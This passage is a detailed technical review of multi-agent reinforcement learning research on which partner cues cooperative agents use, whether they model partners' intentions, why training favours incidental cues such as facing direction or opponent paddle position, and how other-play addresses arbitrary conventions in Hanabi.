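The message improved scores as well as changing actions. The researchers sorted 12 partners that the agent had not encountered before into four groups by how often they were out of sight. The agent scored higher with its message in every group, and the benefit was largest with the partners that were hidden most often.

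The agent does use remembered information about its partner, but it is less clear which cues that information comes from, because the belief state pools everything in the masked observations. The belief state predicted a hidden partner's location better than a rule that extended the partner's last movement, which suggests that it draws on more than the last known position and direction. The layout probably contributes grounded information. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the full agent scored 125.8 against 77.3 for the next best method, and Yang and colleagues point out that the narrow loop leaves a hidden partner few places to go.

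### Was orientation really a shortcut?

Yang and colleagues' concern about orientation is reasonable. In many grid games a cook turns to face the way it moves, so its orientation adds little information beyond its last action, which is often a fair guess at the next one. An agent whose belief state relied on orientation would have little information about its partner once the partner was out of view.

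However, they report no separate test of the masking. Their experiments add or remove larger parts of the agent. In the most open kitchen, an agent with the improved training partners but no belief state scored 181.6. Adding only the predictions about behaviour raised the score to 211.0, adding only those about location raised it to 213.2, and adding both raised it to 249.0. None of these versions restores the belief state's orientation channel.

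One control experiment comes a little closer to testing the effect of orientation. The researchers modified GAMMA, an earlier method that trains an agent with computer-generated partners, so that its main network also predicted the partner's location and current action. That network presumably had access to orientation, and its score fell from 163.3 to 88.7. But the drop can't be attributed to orientation, because the control also used different prediction targets and had one network both predict and choose actions.

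Even with the masking, the agent can still use orientation in its other summary, which it uses to choose actions. Yang and colleagues' decision to mask orientation fits Grupen's finding that trained agents tend to use direction, but it was a precaution and shouldn't count as a second measurement.

### Waiting for a late teammate

A partner's timing is hard to separate from its position, because a partner that is running late is also in a different place. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) came close to testing timing directly in *MAWAM*, using four simulated robot arms that pass a shoe down a line. At the second handover, they paused the giving arm for 16 control steps (0.8 seconds) after it released the shoe. They ran each of 100 starting conditions with and without the pause and measured how much later the receiving arm began to move.

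| | Arms share information | No exchange between arms |
|---|---|---|
| Median delay in the receiver's start | 12 steps | 6 steps |
| Median delay in its grasp | 9 steps | 1.5 steps |
| Success without the hold | 95% | 39% |
| Success with the hold | 99% | 44% |

The receiver clearly adjusted its timing. In 18 episodes the giver grasped the shoe again after the pause, which gave the receiver another reason to wait, but the median delay was still 10 steps when those episodes were excluded. The large gap in success is weak evidence about timing because it also appeared without the hold.

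It is less clear what the receiver was adjusting to. An arm that stays beside the shoe is in the way, so the receiver may have waited for the space to clear. A single network, trained on demonstrations instead of by trial and error, also generated the movements of all four arms together, so the receiver was not reading a separate agent in the usual sense. When planning the receiver's next movement, the network could directly use the giver's state and the movement it was planning for the giver.

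The version without exchange is closer to two cooks in a kitchen, because each arm had its own camera and a view from a shared one, but no access to the other arms' internal data. The receiver in this version still waited a median of six steps. That smaller number may be more relevant to what agents pick up from watching each other.

### The cues compared

Designers can also supply a cue. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, gave each agent its partner's attention map, which shows how strongly the partner's network weights each part of the scene. Training also encouraged the agents to attend to the same objects. In a simple test, two players had to pick the same card out of five after seven rounds of pointing. Separately trained agents coordinated better with this method than with the alternatives, in this game and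 in two harder ones. Agents can't normally see a partner's attention map, so these results show what agents can do with a helpful signal they are given, but not which cues they find on their own.

One of the harder games was an OvercookedV2 kitchen in which only one cook sees the recipe. The other must infer it from its partner's behaviour, especially which ingredients the partner carries and puts in the pot. Carried ingredients are therefore a likely cue, though the task's design is weaker evidence of this than an experiment that alters what the partner carries.

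| Cue | Task | Kind of test | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate's facing direction | Tomato-soup kitchen | Grupen overwrote the estimate inside trained networks | Strong for the cooks tested, with some doubt about leakage |
| Whether the teammate holds soup | The same kitchen, with cooks trained without direction | The same | Fairly strong, but only for the retrained cooks |
| Teammates' positions and headings | Chase with three pursuers | Grupen and colleagues trained a comparison team that couldn't see teammates, and measured influence | Moderate that the information helps; weak on position alone |
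| Remembered information about a hidden partner | Burrito kitchen with a limited view | Yang and colleagues zeroed the belief message | Strong that the agent uses it; the cues behind it are unknown |
| Orientation as a shortcut | The same burrito kitchen | None; the researchers masked it in advance | Weak |
| Teammate's lateness | Shoe relay with four simulated arms | Fan and colleagues held one arm still | Strong that the receiver waits; weak on timing as a separate cue |
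| Ingredients a partner carries | OvercookedV2 kitchen with a hidden recipe | Inferred from the design of the task | Weak |
| Partner's attention map, supplied by design | Card game and two others | Benintendi and colleagues compared training methods | Moderate that it helps; not an incidental cue |

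## Do agents represent what a partner intends, or only react?

An agent can use a cue without representing anything about its partner's plans. Suppose a cook fetches a dish when its partner faces the pot. The cook's network might link the direction its partner faces directly to fetching a dish. Or it might combine that direction with other cues, such as what the partner is holding, to estimate whether the partner is about to fill the pot, and act on that estimate. Either network would produce the same behavior most of the time. But if the partner faces the pot empty-handed, a cook with the first network still fetches a dish, while a cook with the second may not.

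The second cook has a partner model, which is information inside an agent about its partner's goal, skill or next action. Most evidence for partner models comes from linear probes, which show that a network contains certain information but not that the agent acts on it.

### Predicting a teammate's landmark

In the cooperative navigation task, three agents have 25 time steps to cover three landmarks, one each. Matiisen and colleagues recorded 4,000 episodes of trained agents. For each time step, they fitted a separate probe that used the activations in one agent's network to predict which landmark each teammate would be covering at the end.

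These agents see where their teammates are but not how fast or which way they are moving, and they have no memory to work it out from. The main cue to a teammate's target is where everyone is at that moment.

Using the first of the network's two hidden layers, the probe identified the right landmark 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 33% for a random guess. The extended version that Matiisen and colleagues published in the journal *Stats* in 2022 reports 55% to 80%, but it left out episodes in which a teammate did not end up on exactly one landmark, which may explain part of the increase. Accuracy rose over the course of each episode. It was lower when the probe used the second layer, which is closer to the choice of action, and close to chance when it used the raw observations.

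It's tempting to conclude that the first layer works out what the teammates are trying to do. But it may only be working out distances. Matiisen and colleagues suggest that the network might treat the landmark nearest to each teammate as its target, which would explain why the probe beat chance even at the first time step. To find out whether a teammate at position a is closer to landmark l₁ or l₂, one can compare the squared distances:

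‖l₁ − a‖² − ‖l₂ − a‖² = ‖l₁‖² − ‖l₂‖² − 2a · (l₁ − l₂)

A negative result means that l₁ is closer. The right-hand side multiplies coordinates together, but a linear probe can only add them with fixed weights. A hidden layer can approximate the products, so a probe would do better on that layer than on the raw observations even if the network computed only distances. A layer with random, untrained weights might produce some of the same improvement, but the study did not test one.

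Accuracy stayed below 100% even at the last step, when the answer depends only on where the teammates are. Matiisen and colleagues point out that an agent only needs information about whether its target landmark will be free, not about which teammate is going where. That is still information about the teammates' intentions, but much less than a model of each one's plan.

### Favourite landmarks

The standard training method produced agents with favourite landmarks. In one training run, the third agent took landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which each agent covered a different landmark. A probe could predict that agent's target without any information about the episode, and its teammates could have learned to avoid landmark 3 without watching that agent. For the probe experiment, the researchers therefore trained new agents and shuffled their order for each episode, so that an agent could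 not count on a particular teammate always appearing in the same place in its observations.

Another test put one trained agent with two unfamiliar, scripted partners that always went straight to fixed landmarks, leaving one landmark free. The team covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes when landmark 3 was free, but in only 5% when landmark 1 was free and 2% when landmark 2 was free. The same agent and its training partners had covered all three in 48% of episodes.

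The table gives average success rates over five training runs for the standard method and three variants, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Training method | With training partners | With two scripted partners |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.2% | 31.0% (29.9) |
| Order of agents shuffled for each episode | 43.0% | 40.4% (5.5) |
| One network shared by all agents | 32.8% | 38.0% (5.3) |
| Several alternative policies for each agent | 60.8% | 29.5% (32.4) |

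Shuffling made the agents worse with their training partners and better with the scripted ones. The improvement with scripted partners had a p-value of 0.044, which probably overstates the evidence because the 45 results behind each average came from only five training runs. Even the shuffled agents collided about ten times as often with scripted partners as with training partners, perhaps because the scripted partners never gave way.

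The probes can't show whether the improvement came from better reading of teammates. The standard agents' favourites made their probe results misleading, so the results don't allow a fair comparison of how much each kind of agent represented about its teammates. Shuffling may have helped simply by weakening the favourites.

### A partner's speed at two jobs

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) looked for a different kind of partner model. They asked whether an agent rewarded for making soup in Overcooked, but never for predicting its partner, would learn to represent how good that partner was at different jobs.

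The partner could fill the pot and serve the soup. Each job had a cooldown, the number of time steps between one action and the next, so a lower number meant a faster partner. The researchers drew the two cooldowns independently from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 in training, and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 in testing. Both sets include 2 and 3, so 4 of the 25 possible test combinations could also have come up in training.

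The learning cook had a cooldown of 2 for everything, and an extra action that set which job its partner did. The researchers compared it with three others:

| Cook | Memory | Training partners | Controls the partner's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Yes | Varied | Yes |
| Feed-forward | No | Varied | Yes |
| Single-partner | Yes | One | Yes |
| Non-influential | Yes | Varied | No |

Across five small kitchens, the main cook made more soup than the feed-forward and single-partner cooks. It was also better at giving partners the job they were faster at.

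The researchers then used probes to read the partner's speeds from the memory of the three recurrent cooks. At the start of a game, these probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy rose as the game went on and was highest for the main cook. This suggests that the cook picks up information about its current partner during play, since habits fixed in its weights could not provide that information.

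But probe accuracy also rose for the single-partner cook, which had no need to tell partners apart. A fast partner changes the kitchen more often than a slow one, and a recurrent network may encode those changes whether or not they are useful. So a probe's ability to read a partner's speed is weak evidence of a learned partner model, and the main cook's advantage over the others is better evidence.

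That advantage may not be typical, because the researchers trained five versions of a cook for each kitchen and kept the best. They also tested the probes on the same 46 partners used to fit them, changing only the starting conditions. A probe could therefore succeed by recognizing particular partners, even if the memory didn't represent speed on a scale that extends to new partners.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a cook with partner swaps in about half of its practice games. They then tested it in a 600-step game, where halfway through they replaced a partner who was fast at filling the pot with one who was fast at serving, without resetting the cook's memory. Soup production recovered after the swap in all three kitchens, and the cook moved the new partner mostly to serving. The cook's memory also came to resemble its memory in games played entirely with a partner like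 the second one.

The cook was clearly adapting, but it might not need much of a model of its partner to do that. It could leave the partner on one job while the pair is making soup steadily, and try the partner on the other job when progress slows. This rule requires a record of recent progress, but no estimate of how fast the partner is at each job.

### Why control over the partner mattered

The non-influential cook met the same variety of partners as the main cook, but the probes predicted the partners' speeds less accurately from its memory than from any other recurrent cook's. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents develop models of their partners when they have a use for them.

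This makes sense, because training strengthens whatever increases reward, and knowing a partner's speed increases reward only if it changes what the agent should do. If R(a, z) is the expected amount of soup when the agent makes choice a with a partner of type z, the value of knowing the type is

V = E_z[max_a R(a, z)] − max_a E_z[R(a, z)]

The first term is the average result when the agent makes the best choice for each partner. The second is the average result when it makes the best single choice for all of them.

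Suppose half the partners are fast at filling pots and half are fast at serving. A pair delivers 10 soups when the partner does the job it's fast at and 4 when it does the other. A cook that gives every partner the same job averages 7 soups, while one that knows its partner's strength can assign the faster job and get 10, so knowing adds 3 soups. If the cook can't choose the partner's job, its best option may be to do the other job however fast the partner is. Knowing the partner's strength would then add nothing, though in practice it might still help a little with timing.

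Another result supports this explanation. When the researchers gave the learning cook a cooldown shorter than 2, it tended to learn a policy that ignored its partner's abilities. A cook fast enough to do most of the work itself has less need to know what its partner is good at.

But the non-influential cook may also have had less evidence. Its partner did one job for the first half of the game and the other for the second, so the cook couldn't see the partner's speed at the second job until halfway through. A cook that controls its partner can try the partner on both jobs early. This might also explain why speeds were easier to read from the single-partner cook, which kept that control. To separate the two explanations, researchers could record the jobs that the main cook assigns and have the non-influential cook's partner follow the same sequence. Both cooks would then see similar evidence,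 but only the main cook could use it to assign jobs.

### Cooks that can't see their partner

In their third experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues let the cook observe only its own position, its orientation and the object it was holding. The partner's job was to fill the pot, and the researchers varied its competence by changing how often it acted at random. The six test partners did so on 0%, 5%, 10%, 90%, 95% or 100% of steps.

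The cook can't use the partner's position, direction or load as a cue, but it can notice the results of its own actions. If it takes a dish to the pot and gets soup, the pot must have held three onions. If it remembers adding only one, the partner must have added the other two. If it tries to add an onion and is still holding it afterwards, the pot is already full. If it tries to step onto a square that appears empty and doesn't move, its partner is probably in the way. Reward adds little information during play, since it normally comes when the cook delivers a soup itself.

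These cues are grounded information, so a cook that relied on them should be able to use them with a new partner.

The blind cook delivered an average of 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for a blind cook trained with a single partner and 1.08 for one without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues take this as evidence that the cook models its partner's competence. The memoryless cook is a weak comparison, because a cook that sees only itself and remembers nothing can't keep track of how many onions it has added. The comparison with the single-partner cook is more relevant, but a fixed routine could explain the difference. For example, a cook could keep adding onions until the pot won't take any more, then fetch a dish. This routine would work with both good and bad partners, though the cook would only be reacting to the pot.

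Researchers could test this by pairing a cook with an incompetent partner and secretly filling the pot during the first part of the game. A cook that only reacts to the pot would go back to adding onions as soon as the help stopped, while one that had estimated its partner's competence should keep bringing a dish for a while, expecting soup.

### Skill is not intention

Even in the experiments where the cook could see everything, the probes measured the partner's skill. The cook had chosen the partner's job, so there was hardly any doubt about the partner's intention. So these experiments show little about whether agents can work out what a partner is about to do.

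A partner's skill usually stays the same throughout a game, so an agent can estimate it from many small observations. But an intention can change within a few steps. An agent playing a cook may have learned that its partner serves quickly and still be unable to predict which of two finished soups the partner will collect next.

Yang and colleagues found a similar difference between their agent's two kinds of prediction about behaviour. Its predictions of the partner's next actions were accurate a few steps ahead and then got worse, while the accuracy of its predictions about the partner's longer-term tendencies changed less with how far ahead it predicted. Other work on partner models has also found skill easier to identify than intention. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) could tell from their agent's memory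 how well trained its partner was, and the agent acted differently with better-trained partners in otherwise identical situations. They describe the information in its memory as broad skill level, not specific intent.

### A small test with three corridors

In the blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, Cao (2026) tested for intention more directly. Two agents started at the bottom of a small grid and had to reach separate goals at the top through three narrow corridors. Each agent knew only its own goal, and they lost points if they collided. Cao used a probe to predict the partner's corridor from one agent's memory. The probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that weights the three corridors equally, rose from 0.344 at the start, about chance level, to 0.903 by the fifth step.

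The grid is only seven rows high, so after five steps the partner may already be in its corridor or right next to it. The post reports no result for a probe on the raw observations, which would show how much the partner's position alone reveals. The two agents also shared one network, and Cao acknowledges that the probe might therefore be detecting something from the shared weights rather than from watching the partner.

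Cao then added the probe's direction for a given corridor to the agent's memory during play. This slightly changed the probabilities of the agent's next actions but not its longer-term behaviour. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had a bigger effect than a random direction. Cao suggests that the direction that best predicts the partner's corridor may not be the one the policy uses. Alternatively, the policy may make little use of the information.

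The method did not work in Overcooked. In the grid, the network's memory kept the layout of the board, so Cao could examine it square by square, but the ready-made Overcooked agents compressed the whole kitchen into 64 numbers before the information reached their memory. When Cao added a direction associated with dishes, the team's score fell by 20 points, the value of one soup, but Cao could not tell whose dish the change represented or where it was. Because the method failed, this result doesn't show that Overcooked agents lack a model of their partner's intentions.

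### What would show that an agent uses the information?

Cao followed Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), whose *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* studied an agent playing alone in Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For each square, probes of the network predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They did much better than probes of the raw board. When the researchers changed the plan represented in the network, the agent carried out the changed plan.

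A similar experiment on partners could use activation patching in the landmark task. Suppose a teammate is heading for landmark 2, and researchers patch in the agent's representation of a teammate heading for landmark 1. If the agent uses this representation, it should avoid landmark 1 and be more likely to go to landmark 2. A random change of the same size should not have that effect.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that one altered action changes the history that later decisions depend on, so the researchers would also need to let the episode continue after the change.

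To distinguish intention from position, the experiment should focus on moments when a teammate is heading for a landmark that isn't the closest one. The agents in the original landmark study would struggle in these moments, because they have no memory and can't see which way their teammates are moving. The experiment would need agents that can remember where a teammate was a few steps ago.

Yang and colleagues zeroed the belief message, which showed that their agent depends on the message but not whether it acts on the information about the partner in it. Replacing the message with one from a game in which the partner made the opposite choice would test that.

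## Why does training favour incidental cues?

An agent's training score depends only on the partners it trains with. If a partner has a reliable habit, using that habit can raise the score as much as, and sometimes more than, using information that would hold for any partner. The clearest account of how such dependence develops comes from agents that act alone. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) show in *Bad Habits* that an agent's own routine can make one fact a proxy for another, and the agent then stops using the fact that matters. They call this policy confounding.

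### The Frozen T-Maze

The main example is a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. The agent always sees its own location, but it sees a green or purple signal only at the start, so it has to remember the colour. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal of that colour, loses 1 for reaching the other, and loses 0.1 at every step.

Suppose the agent learns to take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. From the first step onwards, its location reveals which signal it saw, so it can forget the colour and still reach the right goal every time.

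Suau and colleagues trained agents in this maze with PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns only from games played by the current policy. They then tested the agents in a version with a patch of ice that makes agents slip from the upper path to the lower one, or from the lower to the upper. An agent that saw green could now end up on the purple path, and the trained agents could no longer choose the correct goal. Their scores on the ice rose early in training, then fell as they committed to fixed routes. The paths they slipped onto were also possible in the original maze, but the agents had stopped taking them.

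The researchers also tested directly whether the agents still used the signal. They switched green to purple in an agent's remembered observations, changed nothing else, and measured how much its action probabilities shifted. After 10,000 training steps, the switch had a strong effect at the top right of the maze. By 100,000 steps that effect had disappeared, while the effect at the start, where the agent picks its route, had grown. So the agents had learned to use the signal late in the maze and then lost the ability. This test is better evidence of what the agents use than the failure on the ice.

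### Enough for every situation, or only for the usual ones

Suau and colleagues distinguish two kinds of representation, meaning the set of facts an agent keeps from everything it has observed. A Markov representation predicts the reward and what happens next as well as the full history would, wherever the agent is and whatever it does. In the maze, it must include the signal and the current location. A π-Markov representation has to do so only in the situations that the current policy π visits, for the actions that π takes there. In the maze, location alone is enough after the first step.

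They prove that the second kind never needs more facts than the smallest representation of the first kind, and sometimes needs fewer. In the extreme case, an agent that always stands still needs no facts at all, because nothing ever changes. They also prove that whenever the second kind does need fewer facts, the policy has confounded it. For rewards, this means that

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

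Here Φ(s) is the set of facts the agent keeps in situation s, and a is its action. The left side is the reward in the situations that share these facts and that the policy visits, while the right side covers every possible situation that shares them. At the green goal, the left side is +1 because this agent only arrives there after a green signal, but the right side could be +1 or −1.

They also found that a representation that works under one policy can include facts that are irrelevant to the task. For example, an agent that always follows the same route from the same starting square could choose its moves by the clock, since it is always in the same place at a given time step. An incidental cue, such as a partner's habitual left turn, could work the same way for as long as the partner keeps to its routine.

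These proofs show that a smaller representation exists, but not that training will find it. Suau and colleagues suggest that training finds it partly through forgetting. Once an agent commits to a route, its training data repeat the same few paths, and nothing in the data penalizes the network for losing a fact it needed earlier.

### From one agent to two

The experiments involve single agents, so applying their results to partners is an inference. In self-play, both the agent's policy and its partner's narrow what the agent experiences. As the partner settles into a routine, it visits fewer squares and approaches them the same way each time. Its position, direction and timing then predict its next move better than they did early in training, so the agent gains more from using them.

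The analogy between the maze and the kitchen is inexact. In the maze, the agent's own choices create the correlation, and taking another route through the same maze breaks it. But to each cook, the partner's policy is part of the environment, so a new partner changes the environment. Suau and colleagues treat generalizing to a changed environment as a separate problem. The two cases are closest when both cooks are copies of one network, because the same policy then produces the habit and learns to rely on it.

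*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) offers some evidence that training together narrows what agents can handle. Singh trained two agents against each other in a competitive game about claiming squares on a grid. Against an outside opponent that moved at random, one agent's win rate fell from 73.5% after 8,000 episodes to 21.6% after 12,000. Its win rate against its training opponent stayed near 50%, so the training score did not show the decline. This resembles the rise and fall on the ice, but it happened in a single training run, and Singh did not test which features of the opponent the agent was using.

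### A worked example with two cues

Suppose a cook has to predict whether its partner is going for an onion or a plate, and the two are equally common. The training partner faces left on 95% of onion trips and 5% of plate trips. What the partner carries predicts the trip correctly 80% of the time, and this holds for any partner because it depends on the task. These numbers are invented, but Grupen's cooks did rely on facing direction.

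Bayes' rule gives the probability of an onion trip when the partner faces left:

P(onion | left) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.95

The same calculation gives a 0.95 probability of a plate trip when the partner faces right. A cook that relies on facing direction is therefore correct 95% of the time, compared with 80% for one that relies on the carried item.

Using both cues doesn't improve on this. Suppose the cues err independently, and the partner faces left while carrying something that points to a plate. The odds of an onion trip are

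(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.20 / 0.80) = 4.75

or a probability of about 0.83. The cook should still expect an onion trip. The carried item makes it more or less certain but never changes its best guess, so a cook that ignores the item predicts just as accurately as one that uses it.

Now the cook meets a new partner that faces left on half of its trips, whichever kind they are.

| How the cook predicts the trip | Correct with training partner | Correct with new partner |
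|---|---|---|
| Follows facing direction | 95% | 50% |
| Follows the carried item | 80% | 80% |
| Combines both, using the odds from training | 95% | 50% |
| Combines both, using the right odds for each partner | 95% | 80% |

Most of the mistakes happen when the cues conflict. With the new partner, a cook that follows facing direction is right 80% of the time when the cues agree and 20% of the time when they conflict. The cues also conflict more often, on 50% of trips instead of 23%.

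Following the partner's facing direction is the best policy in training whenever it is more accurate there than the alternative. With the new partner, it is 30 percentage points less accurate than the alternative. Its overall accuracy depends on how often the cook meets strangers. If a share q of the cook's trips involve partners like the new one, following facing direction is correct with probability 0.95 − 0.45q, which drops below the alternative's 0.80 once q exceeds one third. A cook that nearly always works with its training partner is therefore right to follow facing direction.

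Training may favour an incidental cue even when it is no more accurate than the signal it replaces. In the Frozen T-Maze, location was only as accurate as the remembered signal, yet the agents stopped using the signal. Reward alone can't explain that choice, but ease of learning might, or the forgetting that Suau and colleagues describe.

### Reading an opponent's paddle in Pong

The best evidence that trained agents rely on another agent's habit comes from Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer opponent follows the ball up and down, so the height of its paddle correlates with the height of the ball at above 0.99. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) trained agents on the ordinary game, then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The agents' scores fell to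 the level of random play.

The agents didn't need the opponent's position to play well. One kind of agent learned to play both versions when the researchers removed the opponent from its inputs. The researchers suggest that agents relied on the opponent's paddle because the ball flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle a steadier cue.

An unfamiliar screen could also have caused the drop, but Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that performance also falls when the opponent stays visible but stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. They tested simplified versions of other Atari games too, and most agents did much worse on most of them. People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games they tried, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain the agents' lower scores.

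When two cues predict almost equally well, a preference for simple rules may help to decide between them. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, fitted equations to a recording of a person playing Pong. The opponent moves up or down according to where the ball is, but their program produced the rule that the opponent's speed equals the ball's speed. The wrong rule is simpler and fits nearly all of the recording.

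*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) compares two Pong opponents whose habits differ in reliability. Agents scored better in training against an opponent that always tracked the ball than against one that tracked it only when it was approaching, which was half the time. The researchers suspected that the agents were using the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of the ball's position, but did not test this. Both opponents were fixed programs, so these results don't show that joint training makes a partner's habits more reliable.

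### Remedies and their limits

Suau and colleagues suggest giving agents a wider range of experience. In their experiments, this helped in several ways:

- DQN, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, handled the ice well when it kept the last 100,000 steps. With only the last 10,000, its performance declined.
- The smaller store was enough if the agent went on choosing random actions 10% of the time.
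- PPO also coped with the ice when random actions replaced 20% of the agent's choices in training.

Random actions did not help PPO in Key2Door, a corridor where the agent has to collect a key and then open a door at the far end. An agent on its usual route always has the key by the time it nears the door, so it learns to rely on location. A follow-up paper, *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), calculates that in a similar corridor even an agent moving at random has the key on 83% of its visits to the square by the door. Much of the correlation between location and having the key therefore comes from the shape of the corridor, which may be why random actions didn't help.

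The follow-up attributes part of the problem to how PPO weights its experience. Many algorithms use the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q is the expected return from an action and V is the average return for what the network treats as the same situation. Suppose the network goes only by location, and the agent picks the best action 90% of the time. Moving towards the door with the key then has an advantage of 0.006, because success there is routine. Moving towards it without the key has an advantage of −0.994. The rare failure therefore has far more influence on each update than a routine success, which pushes the network to take the key into account.

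Most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch, which removes this effect. In Suau's tests, agents trained without the rescaling coped better when they had to leave their usual paths. Larger batches helped agents trained on raw Q-values in two of the three mazes. All three mazes were built to expose the problem, so Suau draws no conclusions about more complex tasks.

Partners make each of these remedies harder to apply. A cook's own random moves don't break the link between its partner's direction and trips, so the variation has to come from the partner. Stored experience goes out of date as the partner learns. Reweighting can help only if using the safer cue doesn't lower the training score. In the maze, an agent that remembers the signal scores as well as one that forgets it. But in the worked example, following facing direction is the best policy with the training partner, so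 a method that leaves the best policy unchanged can't lead the cook to rely on the carried item instead.

Adding a few unpredictable partners may not be enough either. If a fifth of training trips involve partners whose facing direction is unrelated to their destination, and the cook can't tell the partners apart, facing direction still predicts the destination correctly 86% of the time, more often than the carried item does. Singh replaced the training opponent with a random one in 20% of episodes, and the average win rate over ten runs improved greatly, to 77.1%. But the test opponent used the same random policy, so the agents had already trained against it.

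How the added experience is divided also matters. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) proves that robots can learn shortcuts when each part of the training data has little variety and the parts differ greatly from each other. By analogy, an agent trained with two partners that work at opposite ends of a kitchen, each with its own habits, might still use both partners' habits as cues.

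### What would confirm the mechanism in joint training?

To test this explanation directly, researchers could follow a pair of cooks through training. At regular intervals, they would reverse the partner's facing direction in the cook's observation, leave everything else unchanged, and measure how much the cook's action probabilities shift. They would repeat the measurement with the carried item changed instead, and record how well each cue predicts the partner's trips at that stage. If narrow experience is the cause, the cook should respond more to direction and less to the carried item as the partner's habit becomes more reliable, even though the item is as informative as before.

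These trends could also reflect growing skill, so the test needs a comparison group. Researchers could randomize the direction that some cooks see throughout training, without changing what the partner does. Those cooks should keep using the carried item.

The final test should present cues that conflict. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this with instruction-following robots by pairing each visual cue with the task it did not accompany in training. The researchers count how often the robot attempts the task that the cue suggests, which distinguishes following the cue from other failures. In the kitchen, the partner would face left while carrying something that suggests a plate.

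Researchers would also need to know whether the two agents have to adapt to each other, or whether a predictable partner is enough. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) describes a design that could answer this. In one condition, the partner learns from its games with the agent. In the other, the agent still trains alongside the partner, but the partner learns from separate games and so never adapts to the agent. If agents depend on the partner's habits in both conditions, mutual adaptation isn't necessary.

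Luo and Li did not test cues, and their performance results are mixed. With one learning method, separate partner training raised task completion with unfamiliar partners from 46% to 56% in a navigation task, but it made learning worse in a flocking task. In Overcooked, agents trained with a standard method clearly did worse with unfamiliar partners, scoring 2.99 compared with 18.49 with their training partners.

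In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and maths questions, which benefit from running code. Every factual question carried an irrelevant tag that resembled a web reference. They then tested the cue by giving the model school maths problems with and without the tag. Its search rate was 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without, although it was clear from the questions that searching would not help. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so accuracy alone would not have exposed the habit.

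The researchers also tested a different cue, an instruction about answer format, and varied how reliably it accompanied the factual questions. On harder maths problems, the cue raised the search rate by 21.7 percentage points when the link was perfect, by 11.7 points when it held 80% of the time, and not at all at 70%. Such a threshold would fit the worked example, in which a habit stops being worth following once it is less accurate than the alternative. Reliability wasn't the only influence, because tags resembling computer code raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points even when they accompanied every factual question. Each condition had only one training run, so the position of the threshold is uncertain.

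## What happens when a signal's meaning was settled in training?

In Hanabi, a hint names a colour or rank, and the rules fix only that literal meaning. Agents that train together can settle on additional meanings, but an agent from another training run may have learned different ones.

### One hint and three partners

Suppose the green stack has reached 1, so the team needs a green 2 next. A player's partner points out a single green card in the player's hand. The deck contains three green 1s, two each of the green 2s, 3s and 4s, and one green 5. One of the 1s is on the table and the player can't see any other green cards, so the card could be any of the remaining nine, two of which are 2s. From the rules alone, the chance that it is playable is 2/9, or 22%.

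The player can go further by considering when the partner would give this hint. Let p be the chance from the rules alone, h₁ the probability that the partner gives the hint if the card is playable, and h₀ the probability if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives

P(playable | hint) = p h₁ / (p h₁ + (1 − p) h₀)

The table uses invented hinting rates for three partners.

| Partner's habit | h₁ | h₀ | Chance that the card is playable |
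|---|---|---|---|
| Hints at random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 22% |
| Usually hints at playable cards | 0.9 | 0.1 | 72% |
| Uses colour hints mainly to protect cards for later | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5% |

A player who trained with the second partner has good reason to play the card. If that player is then paired with the third partner, playing it is wrong 95% of the time, and the team loses one of its three lives with each mistake.

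Hu and colleagues examined how Hanabi agents responded to hints after training with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest reinforcement learning method for the game. One agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while a separately trained agent took the same hint to mean "play your second card". SAD agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with separately trained ones.

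### Making arbitrary codes worthless

Hu and colleagues proposed a training method called other-play, which they explain with a variant of their lever game. Nine of the ten levers still pay 1 point if both players pick the same one, but the tenth pays 0.9. Pairs that train together still settle on a full-value lever, so strangers match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would do much better with the 0.9 lever, because it's the only one that both can single out.

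Self-play looks for the policy with the highest expected score J when the two players' parts, π¹ and π², play together. Other-play relabels one player's part first:

Self-play: π* = arg max J(π¹, π²)

Other-play: π* = arg max E_{φ∼Φ} [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

Φ is the set of the game's symmetries, the relabellings that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, these relabellings shuffle the nine full-value levers. If a policy always picks the third lever, its relabelled partner is equally likely to pick any of the nine, so the policy scores 0.11 on average. No relabelling moves the 0.9 lever, so a policy that always picks it scores 0.9.

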